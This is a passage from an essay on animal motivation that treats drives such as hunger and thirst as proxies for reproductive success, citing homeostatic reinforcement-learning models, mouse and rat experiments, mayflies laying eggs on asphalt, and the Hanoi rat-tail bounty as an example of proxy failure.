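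After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that imitated a severe shortage of sodium, which none of them had experienced before. The next day, they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. As soon as the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. The rats did not taste the salt water again until later that day, and they now responded to it as they would to something pleasant. When their sodium levels recovered a few days later, the salt lever attracted them much less.

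The rats could not have learned from experience that salt was good for them in this state, because their only experience of the intense salt water had been unpleasant. They had learned which lever went with the taste, but their tendency to value saltiness when short of sodium must have been inborn, and it was in place before they ever needed it. This is strong evidence for the fourth step of the argument.

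Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula in which the animal's current state adds to the value it has learned. Suppose the learned value of the lever is −2 and a shortage of sodium adds 3. The total is then +1, so the rat approaches a lever it used to avoid. If the state only multiplied the learned value, a greater need for salt would make the lever more repulsive.

However, the rats were approaching a metal lever, not salt. During training, the salt water had arrived whatever they did, so going to the lever had never been a way to get it. In other experiments, rats that were short of sodium for the first time did not repeat an action that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt again. Robinson and Berridge also cite older experiments in which such rats did press a lever they had learned to associate with salt. A bodily need can instantly make a familiar cue attractive,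 but whether it also makes the animal choose an action for its result seems to depend on how the animal learned.

### Reward as a reduction in drive

In the 1940s and 1950s, the leading theory of motivation was the psychologist Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory. It held that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces a drive such as hunger. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a mathematical model and combined it with reinforcement learning, which the simulated creatures also used. For an animal that needs only water, the model has these parts:

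- *H* is the animal's state, meaning how much water is in its body.
- *S* is the set point, the amount it would ideally have.
- *D(H)* is the drive, which grows with the distance between the state and the set point.
- *K* is the amount of water that a drink adds.
- *r* is the reward, which is the amount by which the drink reduces the drive.

If the drive is the square of the deficit, then

D(H) = (S − H)²

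r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If the animal is 4 units short of water and a drink supplies 1 unit, the drive falls from 16 to 9, so the reward is 7. If the animal is only 2 units short, the same drink reduces the drive from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3. If it isn't short at all, the drink raises the drive from 0 to 1 and the reward is −1. The reward from a drink therefore depends on how much the animal needs it.

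The same formula makes the animal cautious. At a deficit of 4, a guaranteed drink of 1 unit gives a reward of 7. A gamble with equal chances of 2 units and nothing gives a reward of either 12 or 0, an average of 6. The animal therefore prefers the guaranteed drink, even though both options supply the same amount of water on average. The full model covers several bodily needs, and in some versions a severe shortage of one thing reduces the reward for getting another.

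Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that seeks as much of this reward as possible will also keep its body as close as possible to the set point, provided that it values earlier rewards more than later ones. Let a reward count for γ times as much with each step of delay, where γ is less than 1. For any path that ends at the set point,

total reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total drive along the way

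The totals on both sides give less weight to later steps. The starting drive is fixed, so the animal can increase its total reward only by reducing the total drive. Suppose an animal starts 2 units short, with a drive of 4, and γ is 0.9. It can go straight to water or wander around first and get thirstier:

| | Straight to water | Wandering first |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit after each step | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
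| Reward at each step | 3, 1, 0 | −5, 8, 1 |
| Total reward, all steps equal | 4 | 4 |
| Total reward, γ = 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.01 |
| Total drive, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 9.9 |

If the animal valued later rewards as much as immediate ones, it would have no reason to go straight to the water, because it could make up for getting thirstier with a bigger reward later. But a real animal might die before it drank. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals prefer to get rewards sooner.

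The proof follows from how the model defines reward. It shows that an animal with this kind of reward would look after its body, but not that real animals have it. Evidence that they do has to come from their behaviour, including behaviour that Hull's theory could not explain.

Hull's theory does not easily explain why animals respond before they need to. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a warning cue, and over eight days the alcohol lowered their temperature less and less. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, which at first moves the body away from its set point.

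The newer model can explain this because it counts later deviations too. With a squared drive, being 2 degrees too cold for an hour adds 4 to the total, while being 1 degree too warm for an hour and then 1 degree too cold for the next adds only 2. The model can also explain why an animal will work for a light that predicts food. This was another problem for Hull, because the light doesn't reduce any drive. In the newer model, the light can gain value through its learned link with food.

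Another problem was that food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, even though it meets the body's need. Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal estimates from taste and other sensations how much a meal or drink will help. They cite an experiment by David McFarland in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working and a yellow one took its place. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and these animals quickly switched to it, then stopped pecking as their thirst passed. For the other group, it delivered the same amount directly to the stomach, and these animals never switched to it.

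When McFarland split the water between the routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount, however much of it had gone through the mouth. The sensation of drinking therefore made them peck, but the total amount of water they had received made them stop.

The rats' sudden interest in salt also fits the model. For a rat with enough sodium, another unit of salt moves its body away from the set point, and the reward is −1. For a rat that is 4 units short, the same unit gives a reward of 7. But this explanation works only if the rat remembers that the lever goes with a salty taste and calculates the value afresh. If it had stored only the lever's past value, it would have kept away from the lever.

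In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the drive falls only when water changes the body's state. But when Zimmerman and colleagues recorded the neurons that make mice drink, the neurons became less active while the blood was still too concentrated. The model must therefore be changed so that the drive to drink also depends on an estimate of what the body's state will soon be.

An animal has to rely on such estimates because the results of its actions arrive so late. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, point out that blood sugar changes minutes or even hours after a meal. They argue that animals therefore control things they can sense right away, such as having food in the mouth, as proxies for the bodily states that will follow. The sensation of drinking is a proxy for water, which is itself a proxy for reproductive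 success. A mouse that licks cold metal gets that sensation without any water.

Even a stable body is only a means to reproduction. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge this, and note that animals sometimes give up their own stability, as when a parent sacrifices itself for its young. Their model also covers only rewards that correspond to something the body regulates, so it leaves out company and novelty. It can explain why a thirsty animal drinks, but not why it might leave the water to defend its nest.

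## How drives are ranked and combined

A thirsty bird that leaves a pond to defend its nest has two needs but can act on only one at a time. According to the fifth step of the argument, drives and other proxies form an organised system in which some serve others. Many biologists and psychologists call this organisation a hierarchy, but they use the word for at least three different arrangements.

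### Three kinds of hierarchy

A bird flies to a pond to drink, and drinking restores its water balance, so these form a hierarchy of means and ends. If the bird valued the flight only as a means, it would stop flying there if the pond dried up.

If the bird is also hungry and a crow has landed near its nest, the bird may chase the crow first, then drink, then eat. This is a hierarchy of priority, in which none of the actions helps the bird do the next.

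Finally, suppose the bird has learned that hawks hunt around the pond in the evening, so it waits until morning to drink. This is a hierarchy of control, in which a learned evaluation holds back an inborn drive, and the drive governs reflexes such as swallowing.

These hierarchies can differ. Water balance is the end that both the flight and the drink serve, but the mechanisms that detect it are among the lowest layers of control. The bird's caution about hawks normally controls its thirst, but severe thirst may take priority over caution. The fifth step is mainly a claim about means and ends. Priority and control have more to do with whether an animal's drives form a single system.

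### When a means becomes a habit

Experimenters can test whether an animal values an action only for its result by making the result less attractive and seeing whether the animal stops. Pezzulo and colleagues discuss experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food and then lost their appetite for it, for example by eating their fill. Rats with little training stopped pressing, but rats with a lot of training carried on.

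The first group pressed the lever to get food. The second group pressed out of habit, and the usual explanation is that a separate habit system had taken over. Pezzulo and colleagues instead propose a single hierarchy. Its lower levels predict what the rat will sense next, and its higher levels take account of whether the rat is hungry. A level has more influence when its predictions are more reliable. After long training, the lower levels predict the sequence of lever, press and food so reliably that information about the rat's appetite no longer affects them.

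Habits like this usually save effort, because checking the value of food before every press is wasteful if the food is nearly always worth having. Both explanations fit the rats' behaviour, so we can't tell from these experiments which is right. The experiments do show that an animal can do one thing as a means to another, as the fifth step requires, and that after practice it can keep doing the first even when it no longer wants the second.

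### Layers of control

The ethologist Niko Tinbergen described a hierarchy of control in his 1951 book *The Study of Instinct*. His main example was a fish, the male three-spined stickleback. In spring, hormonal changes make the male move to shallow water and look for a territory. Once he has one, he is ready to fight, build a nest, mate and care for eggs, and what he does depends on what he meets. A rival with a red belly makes him fight, and the rival's movements then affect whether he threatens, bites or chases the rival.

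Tinbergen proposed that a nervous "centre" for reproduction activates centres for these narrower activities, each of which stays blocked until the right stimulus appears. Later ethologists, including Robert Hinde, criticised the idea that motivation builds up and flows through the system like energy. The stickleback still shows how a broad internal state can make a set of narrower responses available. But a fish controlled this way could build a nest without valuing it as a way to raise young.

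Donald Campbell described a hierarchy of vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. Heylighen explains that selectors that evolved later tend to be more abstract and to anticipate events further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, but an animal that can see the bush and anticipate the pain can avoid getting hurt. Anticipation then controls what the animal does, but it still depends on pain, since the animal would have no reason to avoid a bush that didn't hurt.

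A learned goal may become more independent than this. Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of going to a fancy restaurant, a goal that grows out of a drive to eat or socialise as people learn longer sequences of actions that end in a meal. At first they may reach for food in front of them, and later they learn to open a fridge or shop for dinner. The higher levels of control come to represent outcomes of their own, such as dining at the restaurant, and steer the lower levels towards them, so someone can look for a restaurant without being hungry.

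This differs from the overtrained rats' habit, because the person is still acting to get a result. If Pezzulo and colleagues are right, an instrumental goal can become an intrinsic one. But the restaurant is only an illustration, and someone who isn't hungry might go there for company or because they expect to be hungry later. To show that a goal no longer depends on any drive, an experimenter would have to rule out the other drives it might serve.

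People can also change the drives themselves. Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, points out that we can want chocolate and also want not to want it. He gave up sugar in tea and coffee for his health, and eventually lost the desire for it. Some people who become vegetarians for moral reasons find it hard to give up meat at first but later find it disgusting. In these cases a learned evaluation holds back an older one and, over time, also changes what the person likes.

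### Maslow's pyramid

The best-known hierarchy of needs ranks them by priority. In *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), the psychologist Abraham Maslow put physiological needs such as hunger first, followed by safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation, which means fulfilling one's potential. People usually draw this ranking as a pyramid with hunger and thirst at the bottom. Maslow thought that a need tends to dominate behaviour until it is fairly well satisfied, when the next one becomes more important, though he allowed for exceptions.

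Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) revised the pyramid in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*. Their version starts with physiological needs, followed by self-protection, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting. They removed self-actualisation as a separate need because they thought the activities it covers, such as making art, largely serve status and mating. They drew the levels as overlapping because earlier needs persist after later ones develop. For example, a parent who hears a noise in the night can switch immediately to self-protection.

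Critics objected that this left out what is distinctively human, and some pointed out that parenthood, now at the top, doesn't reliably make people happier. The objection about happiness is weak, because selection can favour a goal that doesn't make people happy. A more serious problem is that Kenrick and colleagues based the order of the levels on evolutionary function, when each motive develops in life, and priority, which can conflict. Parenting comes late in life, but a parent may put a child's safety ahead of a meal.

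The evidence for Maslow's own order is also weak. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research in 1976 and found little support for it. In a 2011 analysis of surveys from 123 countries, Louis Tay and Ed Diener found that people tended to meet basic needs before others, but that good relationships were linked to well-being even when basic needs were unmet. Food and safety may often come first, but the order isn't fixed.

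### Hunger against other needs

Experiments on mice can test priority more directly, because researchers can control what the animals lack and what they can get. In *Hunger-driven motivational state competition*, Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016) found that hunger could suppress thirst, anxiety, inborn fear and interest in other mice, but often only when the hungry mice could get to food. Live Science's *Feel Controlled by Your Hunger?* reports that hunger outweighed thirst in one test where mice that were both hungry and thirsty could either eat or drink.

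Other experiments suggest that hunger can weaken competing motives. According to *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects*, mice that had fasted for 24 hours were less anxious than mice that had fasted for 12 hours or eaten freely. Activating AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, made well-fed mice less anxious too. In *Heightened eating drive and visual food stimuli attenuate central nociceptive processing*, Wright, Li and colleagues (2014) gave 14 people painful laser pulses after either an overnight fast or a large breakfast. The participants rated the pain lower when they were hungry, but only at first.

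Michael Krashes, who led the mouse research, says in Medical Xpress' *Hunger may be more motivating than thirst, anxiety, or fear* (2016) that animals that consistently picked the right motivations survived, while others did not. This is an ultimate, or evolutionary, explanation, and it would be just as true of animals with a fixed ranking as of animals that weighed up their needs each time. We also can't conclude that hunger is stronger than thirst in general, because the result depends on how much food and water the mice have gone without, and a day without food doesn't create the same amount of need as a day without water.

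A follow-up experiment showed how much a drive's priority depends on the situation. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) tested 16 male mice in their home cages, adding food, a sexually receptive female, or both for 20 minutes. They tested the males when well fed and after 18 and 48 hours without food. They also tested well-fed males whose AgRP neurons they activated with light, either during the trial or for 20 minutes beforehand.

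When food was present, hungrier males spent less time pursuing and mating with the female. The males whose AgRP neurons were active throughout the trial spent the least time. When there was no food, the males spent similar amounts of time on mating however hungry they were. Hunger therefore left their interest in mating intact and reduced mating only when they could eat instead.

Males also ate less when a female was present, however hungry they were, and caught up after the researchers took her away. A male intruder did not have this effect. So eating and mating each took time away from the other, which would be hard to explain if one always took priority.

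Female mice ate less in a male's cage than at home, even when the male was absent. Females that had gone 48 hours without food were less receptive to males, but activating the AgRP neurons of well-fed females did not have the same effect. Activating these neurons therefore reproduces only part of what severe hunger does to an animal's priorities.

### Hungry and thirsty at once

Philosophers since Aristotle have wondered what would happen to someone equally hungry and thirsty who stood halfway between food and water. In a later version, a donkey known as Buridan's ass can't choose and starves. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) put mice in much the same position.

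Researchers restricted the food and water of 15 mice, held each mouse's head still and placed two spouts within easy reach, one for water and one for a salty liquid food. One odour signalled that both were available, and the first spout the mouse licked determined which it got. On about a third of trials, a different odour signalled that neither was available. The mice made hundreds of choices in a session and stopped when they had had enough of both.

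Over 22 sessions, the mice chose food many times in a row, switched suddenly to water and later switched back. This behavior did not fit a strict ranking, a rule of always attending to the greater need, or random choice. Under a strict ranking, a mouse would have satisfied one need completely before turning to the other. If it had always attended to its greater need, it would have reduced that need until the two were equal and then alternated regularly. If it had chosen at random, it would have shown no pattern.

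When hunger and thirst were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90 percent of the time. Across all sessions, the lengths of these runs were consistent with a roughly 6 percent chance of ending at each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. The mouse's needs also affected its choices, and it chose water more often when it was thirstier. But its previous choice predicted the next one better than its needs did.

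Richman and colleagues also recorded from neurons across the brains of seven mice. In the second before the odour, when a mouse couldn't know what was coming, the activity of about 20 percent of the neurons carried information about whether it would choose food or water. The mouse already seemed to be in a food-seeking or water-seeking state. Its brain activity predicted its choice less well just before it switched from one to the other.

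To explain this, the researchers treat the state of the brain as the position of a ball on a landscape with two hollows, one for food and one for water:

velocity = *a* × downhill slope + *b* × random push

Here *a* and *b* set the strength of each influence. The hungrier the mouse is, the deeper the food hollow, and eating makes that hollow shallower. The ball usually stays in one hollow, but random pushes sometimes carry it over the ridge into the other. A donkey with this kind of brain wouldn't starve, because the ball would already be in one hollow when someone offered the donkey the choice.

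The researchers used the mice's choices to set the strengths in the model, so the model would be expected to reproduce the general pattern of those choices. A better test was to activate thirst neurons in 10-second bursts in two mice that were hungry but not thirsty. The model predicts that a burst will deepen the water hollow and sometimes tip the ball into it. Some bursts made the mice switch to water, while others had no visible effect. The choice of water could outlast the burst by at least 10 seconds.

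Sticking with one need makes sense in the wild, where food and water may be far apart and an animal that switched after every mouthful would spend much of its day walking between them. The mice stuck with one need even though the spouts were side by side. The researchers measured hunger and thirst by how much each mouse went on to eat and drink in that session. This is a reasonable measure, but it comes from the same behaviour it is supposed to help explain.

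### Whether needs share a common currency

Neither hunger nor thirst always takes priority, so something must determine which one an animal acts on. The animal may compare its different needs on a single internal scale, called a common currency.

Spurrett argues in *The Descent of Preferences* (2018) that selection can favour such a scale because it helps animals use their bodies efficiently. An animal can't walk towards food and water at the same time if they are in opposite directions, and each choice takes energy and time and exposes it to danger. Preferences, by which he means internal states that represent the expected value of an action or situation, would let it compare the choices. These states needn't be conscious, and they change with the animal's needs.

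Calories wouldn't work as the common scale for comparing drives, because water or time is sometimes what an animal lacks most. The scale therefore has to be more abstract than any one need.

A fixed ranking of drives would, in Spurrett's phrase, "leave money on the table". In Keramati and Gutkin's model, for example, the drive for something is the square of the shortage. Suppose an animal is 1 unit short of water and 5 units short of food, and has time to get one unit of either before dark. Water would reduce its total drive by 1, and food would reduce it by 9. If thirst always came first, the animal would choose the water even though food would reduce its total drive more.

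The philosopher Kim Sterelny is less convinced that animals need preferences. By Spurrett's summary, he argues in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that other animals may try to deceive an animal, but the parts of its own body share its interests and gain nothing by sending it false signals. The animal can therefore rely on simple drives in a fairly fixed hierarchy. A sea slug, for example, will eat almost anything, including eggs, but while laying its own it releases a hormone that suppresses feeding, so it doesn't have to compare the value of a meal with that of its offspring.

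Spurrett replies that internal signals can be unclear even when they are honest. Artificial sweeteners activate sugar receptors, and how salt receptors respond depends partly on how much sodium the body already contains. The genes in one animal can also have conflicting interests, which matters for what Okasha calls unity of purpose, the condition that an organism's traits evolved to serve one overall end.

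Part of the disagreement is about words. Sterelny uses "preference" for a state that represents a goal, while Spurrett requires only that it represent a value. If a drive represents how strong a need is, Spurrett thinks it may meet much of his definition of a preference. *The benefits of rule following* makes a different distinction, treating organisms that run on drives as reacting with behavioural reflexes. Hunger and thirst in mice are more flexible than reflexes, since they can affect learned choices.

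Heylighen denies that organisms combine their evaluations into a single score. He thinks many partly independent selectors assess different things over different periods. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to AI researchers who had argued that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues accept that the brain may have something like a common currency, but point out that its "exchange rate" changes, since food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one.

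This rules out only a fixed exchange rate. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the value of a drink changes with the animal's thirst, but every reward is a single number. The preferences Spurrett describes also change with the animal's state.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that adding up needs with fixed weights can miss the best option. Suppose an animal is 10 units short of both water and food and can visit one of three places:

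| | Water | Food | Total drive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Berry patch | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Marsh | 4 | 4 | 72 |

If the animal gives water and food fixed weights that add up to 1, the marsh always scores 4 and at least one of the other places scores 5 or more. The animal will therefore never choose the marsh, although the marsh would leave it with the lowest total drive. This mistake comes from using fixed weights. The example doesn't show that the animal needs more than one scale, because total drive is itself a single scale.

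Their objection about strict rankings is stronger. If any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any amount of food, and both can vary continuously, no single scoring system can represent the ranking. But an animal probably can't detect infinitely small differences. If it can distinguish ten levels of each, numbered 0 to 9, then 10 × safety + food puts every combination in the right order. An animal could therefore have both a strict ranking and a common scale, though it would have little reason to calculate the score if safety always came first.

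Spurrett doesn't expect a perfect common currency either. He thinks animals probably have a patchwork of comparisons, with shortcuts for urgent cases such as escaping a predator. An animal might compare foods carefully but use a simpler rule to decide when to stop foraging. This is close to Heylighen's view, though they still disagree about how many of an animal's needs share a scale.

### What would settle the dispute

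Some experiments suggest that animals compare very different rewards. Spurrett describes work by Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover in which rats chose between sugar solution and rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats took account of what they would give up, even when one option combined both rewards. Shizgal and Conover concluded that orderly choice requires a single scale. Spurrett makes the weaker claim that a single scale is one way to achieve orderly choice.

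In monkeys, the activity of neurons that help control eye movements varied with the value of the reward for looking in a particular direction. Later work found that such neurons responded to the value of both drinks and social rewards. In people, *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses between abstract desirability and food incentive* reports that some of the same brain regions were active when participants judged food and when they judged how desirable abstract things were. According to the paper, this overlap doesn't mean the brain represents both in the same way. The same region could be involved in two kinds of value without representing them on a shared scale.

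The behavior of mice that were both hungry and thirsty doesn't show whether the two drives share a common scale. In the landscape model, both needs shape one landscape, which looks like a common scale. But two separate drives that suppressed each other, with some randomness, might also produce long runs of eating or drinking and sudden switches between them.

A stronger test would need at least three rewards. Suppose a mouse chooses equally often between three drops of food and two drops of water, and between two drops of water and a minute with another mouse. If it uses one scale, it should also choose equally often between three drops of food and the minute of company. Richman and colleagues compared only food and water, and Burnett and colleagues set hunger against several motives without checking whether those motives were consistent with one another. The test would also require keeping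 the mouse's needs steady, because every drop it swallowed would change the value of the next. Even if the mouse passed, it might only be behaving as if it had a common scale, so researchers would still have to look for the scale in its brain.

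## When drives and reproductive success come apart

An animal that follows its drives usually also improves its chances of reproducing, so its ordinary behaviour can't show whether it is seeking water or the offspring that water makes possible. To find out which, we need cases in which following a drive leaves the animal with fewer offspring. If "thirst" were only a name for one way of seeking reproductive success, an animal should stop acting on it when drinking no longer helped it reproduce.

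### Mayflies that lay their eggs on roads

Mayflies spend most of their lives underwater as larvae. The adults live just long enough to mate and lay their eggs on the surface of a river or lake. Near a mountain creek outside Budapest, however, large numbers of females were laying their eggs, in packets of 6,000 to 9,000, on a dry asphalt road, where every egg dies.

Some entomologists thought mayflies used roads as landmarks for gathering, and others thought they mistook the shine of a wet road for water. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) found both explanations inadequate because mayflies don't lay eggs on landmarks and these roads were often completely dry.

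They suspected polarised light instead. Light waves normally vibrate in many directions, but light reflected off water vibrates mostly horizontally. Many water insects can see this and use it to find water. Smooth, dark asphalt reflects light in the same way.

To test the idea, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road, each one metre by two, and changed their positions at random. They then counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds, and repeated the count through the evening. Their counts add up as follows:

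| Species and evening | Surface | Landings |
|---|---|---|
| *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, 23 May 1996 | Shiny black plastic | 530 |
| | Shiny white plastic | 10 |
| | Aluminium foil | 4 |
| *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, 17 June 1996 | Shiny black plastic | 217 |
| | Slightly shiny black cloth | 38 |
| | Matt white cloth | 3 |
| *Epeorus silvicola*, 6 May 1997 | Shiny black plastic | 241 |
| | Matt black cloth | 1 |
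| | Matt white cloth | 0 |

The black plastic that attracted the mayflies reflected strongly polarised light. The slightly shiny black cloth polarised light weakly and attracted a few. Neither shininess nor darkness was enough on its own, since the mayflies ignored shiny white plastic and foil as well as matt black cloth. Warmth can't explain the difference, because the plastic sheets and the foil were equally warm.

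The mayflies' behaviour on the road fits this explanation. After mating, females flew across a smooth, dark patch of asphalt, turned back at its edge and touched down several times before laying. They did none of this over rough or pale patches.

The experiment separates the proxy from the benefit, as the fourth step of the argument requires, and the animals follow the proxy. However, mayflies may have only a fixed response to polarised light, like *Euglena* swimming towards a lamp. The experiment therefore shows that selection produces animals that follow proxies, but not whether finding water is rewarding to a mayfly.

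### Stimuli stronger than the natural ones

Niko Tinbergen described an oystercatcher, a shorebird, that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own. Ethologists use the term "supernormal stimulus" for an artificial stimulus that gets a stronger response than the natural one. A preference for bigger eggs would have done no harm while all the eggs in a nest were real.

Some artificial surfaces may be supernormal stimuli for water insects, attracting them more strongly than water does. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that natural water polarises 30 to 70 percent of the light it reflects, while man-made objects such as cars commonly polarise 80 to 99 percent. An insect that always preferred the most strongly polarised light would choose a black car over a pond.

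An "evolutionary trap" occurs when rapid change makes a formerly reliable cue lead animals to prefer something that reduces their fitness. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) describes one at a bridge over the Danube. Female mayflies of this species fly upstream before laying their eggs, which makes up for the current carrying the eggs and larvae downstream. The bridge interrupts the trail of polarised light they follow, its lamps draw them upwards, and many then lay their eggs on the asphalt and die there. About 99 percent of the dead mayflies on the road were female.

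To test the two kinds of light separately, the researchers shone a lamp over the river from the bank, with and without a polarising filter, at the same brightness. Polarised light attracted 5 to 10 times as many mayflies on average. Young males, which have to shed their skins on land before they can mate, avoided the asphalt and landed on pale concrete beside it. So both sexes behaved as though the asphalt were water, which only the females had a reason to land on.

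Szaz and colleagues call the road a supernormal cue, but they didn't give mayflies a direct choice between the road and the river, and the lamps had already lured the females away from the water. They also doubt that one bridge threatens the Danube's mayfly population, because each female lays so many eggs. A trap can keep many individuals from reproducing successfully without having much effect on the population.

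Many species seem to avoid such traps. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues put four trays beside water at 20 sites in western Mexico. Two trays polarised light strongly and two weakly, and one tray of each kind held water. At every locality, some of the local dragonflies and damselflies ignored the trays. Two of the four most common visitors showed no clear preference for polarised light or for water. But 130 of the 136 insects that used the trays were males, which came to perch, patrol and fight, so we can learn little from the experiment about where females would lay eggs.

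Cues other than light can also mislead. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* describes young reef fish that settle on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species are there.

### Mistaken about fitness, or not aiming at it

Someone could accept all this and still hold that the mayfly is seeking offspring and has perhaps only mistaken a road for a river. An animal that cared only about fitness but had bad information would also lay its eggs on asphalt.

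To separate these possibilities, researchers can give the animal better information and see whether its behaviour changes. Mayflies are unsuitable for this test, since a female dies long before her eggs would have hatched. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that in some traps the animal cannot learn, because it faces the choice only once in its life.

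People are a better test because they often know how a drive is connected to its evolutionary benefit. A couple using contraception know that sex is unlikely to lead to a child, and many would be dismayed if it did, so they aren't having sex in the mistaken belief that it will produce one. If they wanted sex only as a means to having children, reliable contraception would remove their reason for having it.

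Artificial sweeteners are a similar case. Aspartame is about 200 times as sweet as sugar, according to John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. People buy it for the sweetness without the calories.

Williams's example of people who eat more candy than fruit is weaker evidence than it looks. Cravings for fat and carbohydrates have helped to cause an obesity epidemic, according to *The evolution of personality disorders*. But illness after people have finished having children may barely affect their fitness, so the epidemic doesn't by itself show that appetite no longer promotes reproductive success. Researchers usually call such cases "mismatches" in humans and "traps" in other species, according to *Evolution of the polycrisis*, though the idea is much the same.

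Falling birth rates are the largest human case. Rayo and Robson point to the demographic transition, when people had fewer children as incomes rose. If people valued everything else only for its contribution to offspring, they should have spent at least some of the extra income on raising more children. Rayo and Robson conclude that people readily give up expected offspring to consume more of other things.

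Small families may be a good reproductive strategy, because parents can do more for each child. But a couple who have two children instead of four need each child to leave twice as many descendants to make up the difference. That might happen where children need an inheritance to marry. It seems less likely where the children also have small families.

People may still value children when birth rates fall. An individual with the preferences in Rayo and Robson's model would value offspring but accept slightly fewer of them in return for more food. Birth rates also depend on factors such as the cost of housing and the age at which people marry. Contraception is clearer evidence that drives can diverge from reproductive success, because the same person wants sex and deliberately prevents conception.

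### Executing adaptations or maximising fitness

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that organisms are adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. Selection kept the mechanisms that worked for an organism's ancestors, and the organism runs those mechanisms in whatever surroundings it is in. On this view, the number of offspring a behaviour produces today may reveal little about why the organism does it. It is more useful to ask what the mechanism responds to and what that response achieved in the past.

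In an essay on organisms that fake their own rewards, Tomasik (2014) writes that people value concrete things that are proxies for fitness, such as their own happiness and that of others, but that they come closer to maximising fitness when they plan how to gain wealth and power.

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction, can reasonably reply that they often predict correctly what an animal will do by working out what would be best for its fitness. The great tits that did well at their bandit problem are an example. Where an animal lives affects its fitness so much that selection should produce good choices of habitat too. Traps get attention because they are surprising, and most involve something people have recently built or changed.

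These positions are closer than they sound. A behavioural ecologist needn't think that a great tit calculates its fitness, and Tooby and Cosmides would expect the tit's mechanisms to work well in a wood like those its ancestors lived in. The two sides disagree about how well behaviour serves reproduction in new conditions, which probably varies a great deal. An animal that checks several cues, or lives long enough to learn from a bad choice, should do better than one that chooses only once, using a single cue.

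Vromen's objection to inferring mechanisms from behaviour applies here. Mayflies lay their eggs where they detect polarised light. If that light had always come from water, a biologist who wrongly assumed that mayflies evaluate fitness could still have predicted where they would lay their eggs.

Selection can also correct a response that has come to reduce reproductive success. Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert collected very young caterpillars of the spindle ermine moth from five brightly lit urban areas and six dark rural ones, and raised them all in the same conditions. As adults, the urban moths had a 30 percent weaker tendency to fly to a lamp than the rural moths. Moths that flew to lamps presumably left fewer offspring, which would weaken the tendency over generations without any moth having to learn that lamps are dangerous.

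Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, later measured 680 of these moths. Urban males had wings about 4 percent smaller in area than rural males, and females with smaller wings were less likely to reach the lamp. Urban moths may have evolved to fly less in general, perhaps partly because the trees they feed on are more scattered in cities. The caterpillars had spent their first days in the wild, so the researchers couldn't rule out effects of early experience or of the mothers' condition. The study provides good evidence that a harmful response was reduced, but weaker evidence that selection by artificial light reduced it.

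In other cases a harmful preference has persisted. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, selected spider mites for ten generations by their choice of host plant. The mites kept preferring cucumber to tomato, even though this preference had become bad for them.

### When pressure on a proxy weakens it

John and colleagues think many of these cases belong to a wider pattern they call proxy failure. Their opening example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid residents for every rat tail they delivered. People soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents had started breeding rats.

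In their terms, the officials were a *regulator* with a *goal*, fewer rats. They rewarded *agents*, the residents, according to a *proxy*, the number of tails. Failure means that the proxy and the goal diverge, even if only partly. John and colleagues argue that a pressure towards failure arises whenever two conditions hold:

1. The agents' rewards, or their survival, depend on the proxy.
2. There are ways to increase the proxy without serving the goal.

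An organism can cheat on a proxy without intending to, or even being able to intend it. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, so the newborns race to reach one. In one case, 18 newborn opossums reached the pouch to compete for 13 teats. Speed is a proxy for health, but a weak newborn that has put most of its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier rival. Selection produces such shortcuts by preserving whatever traits win the race.

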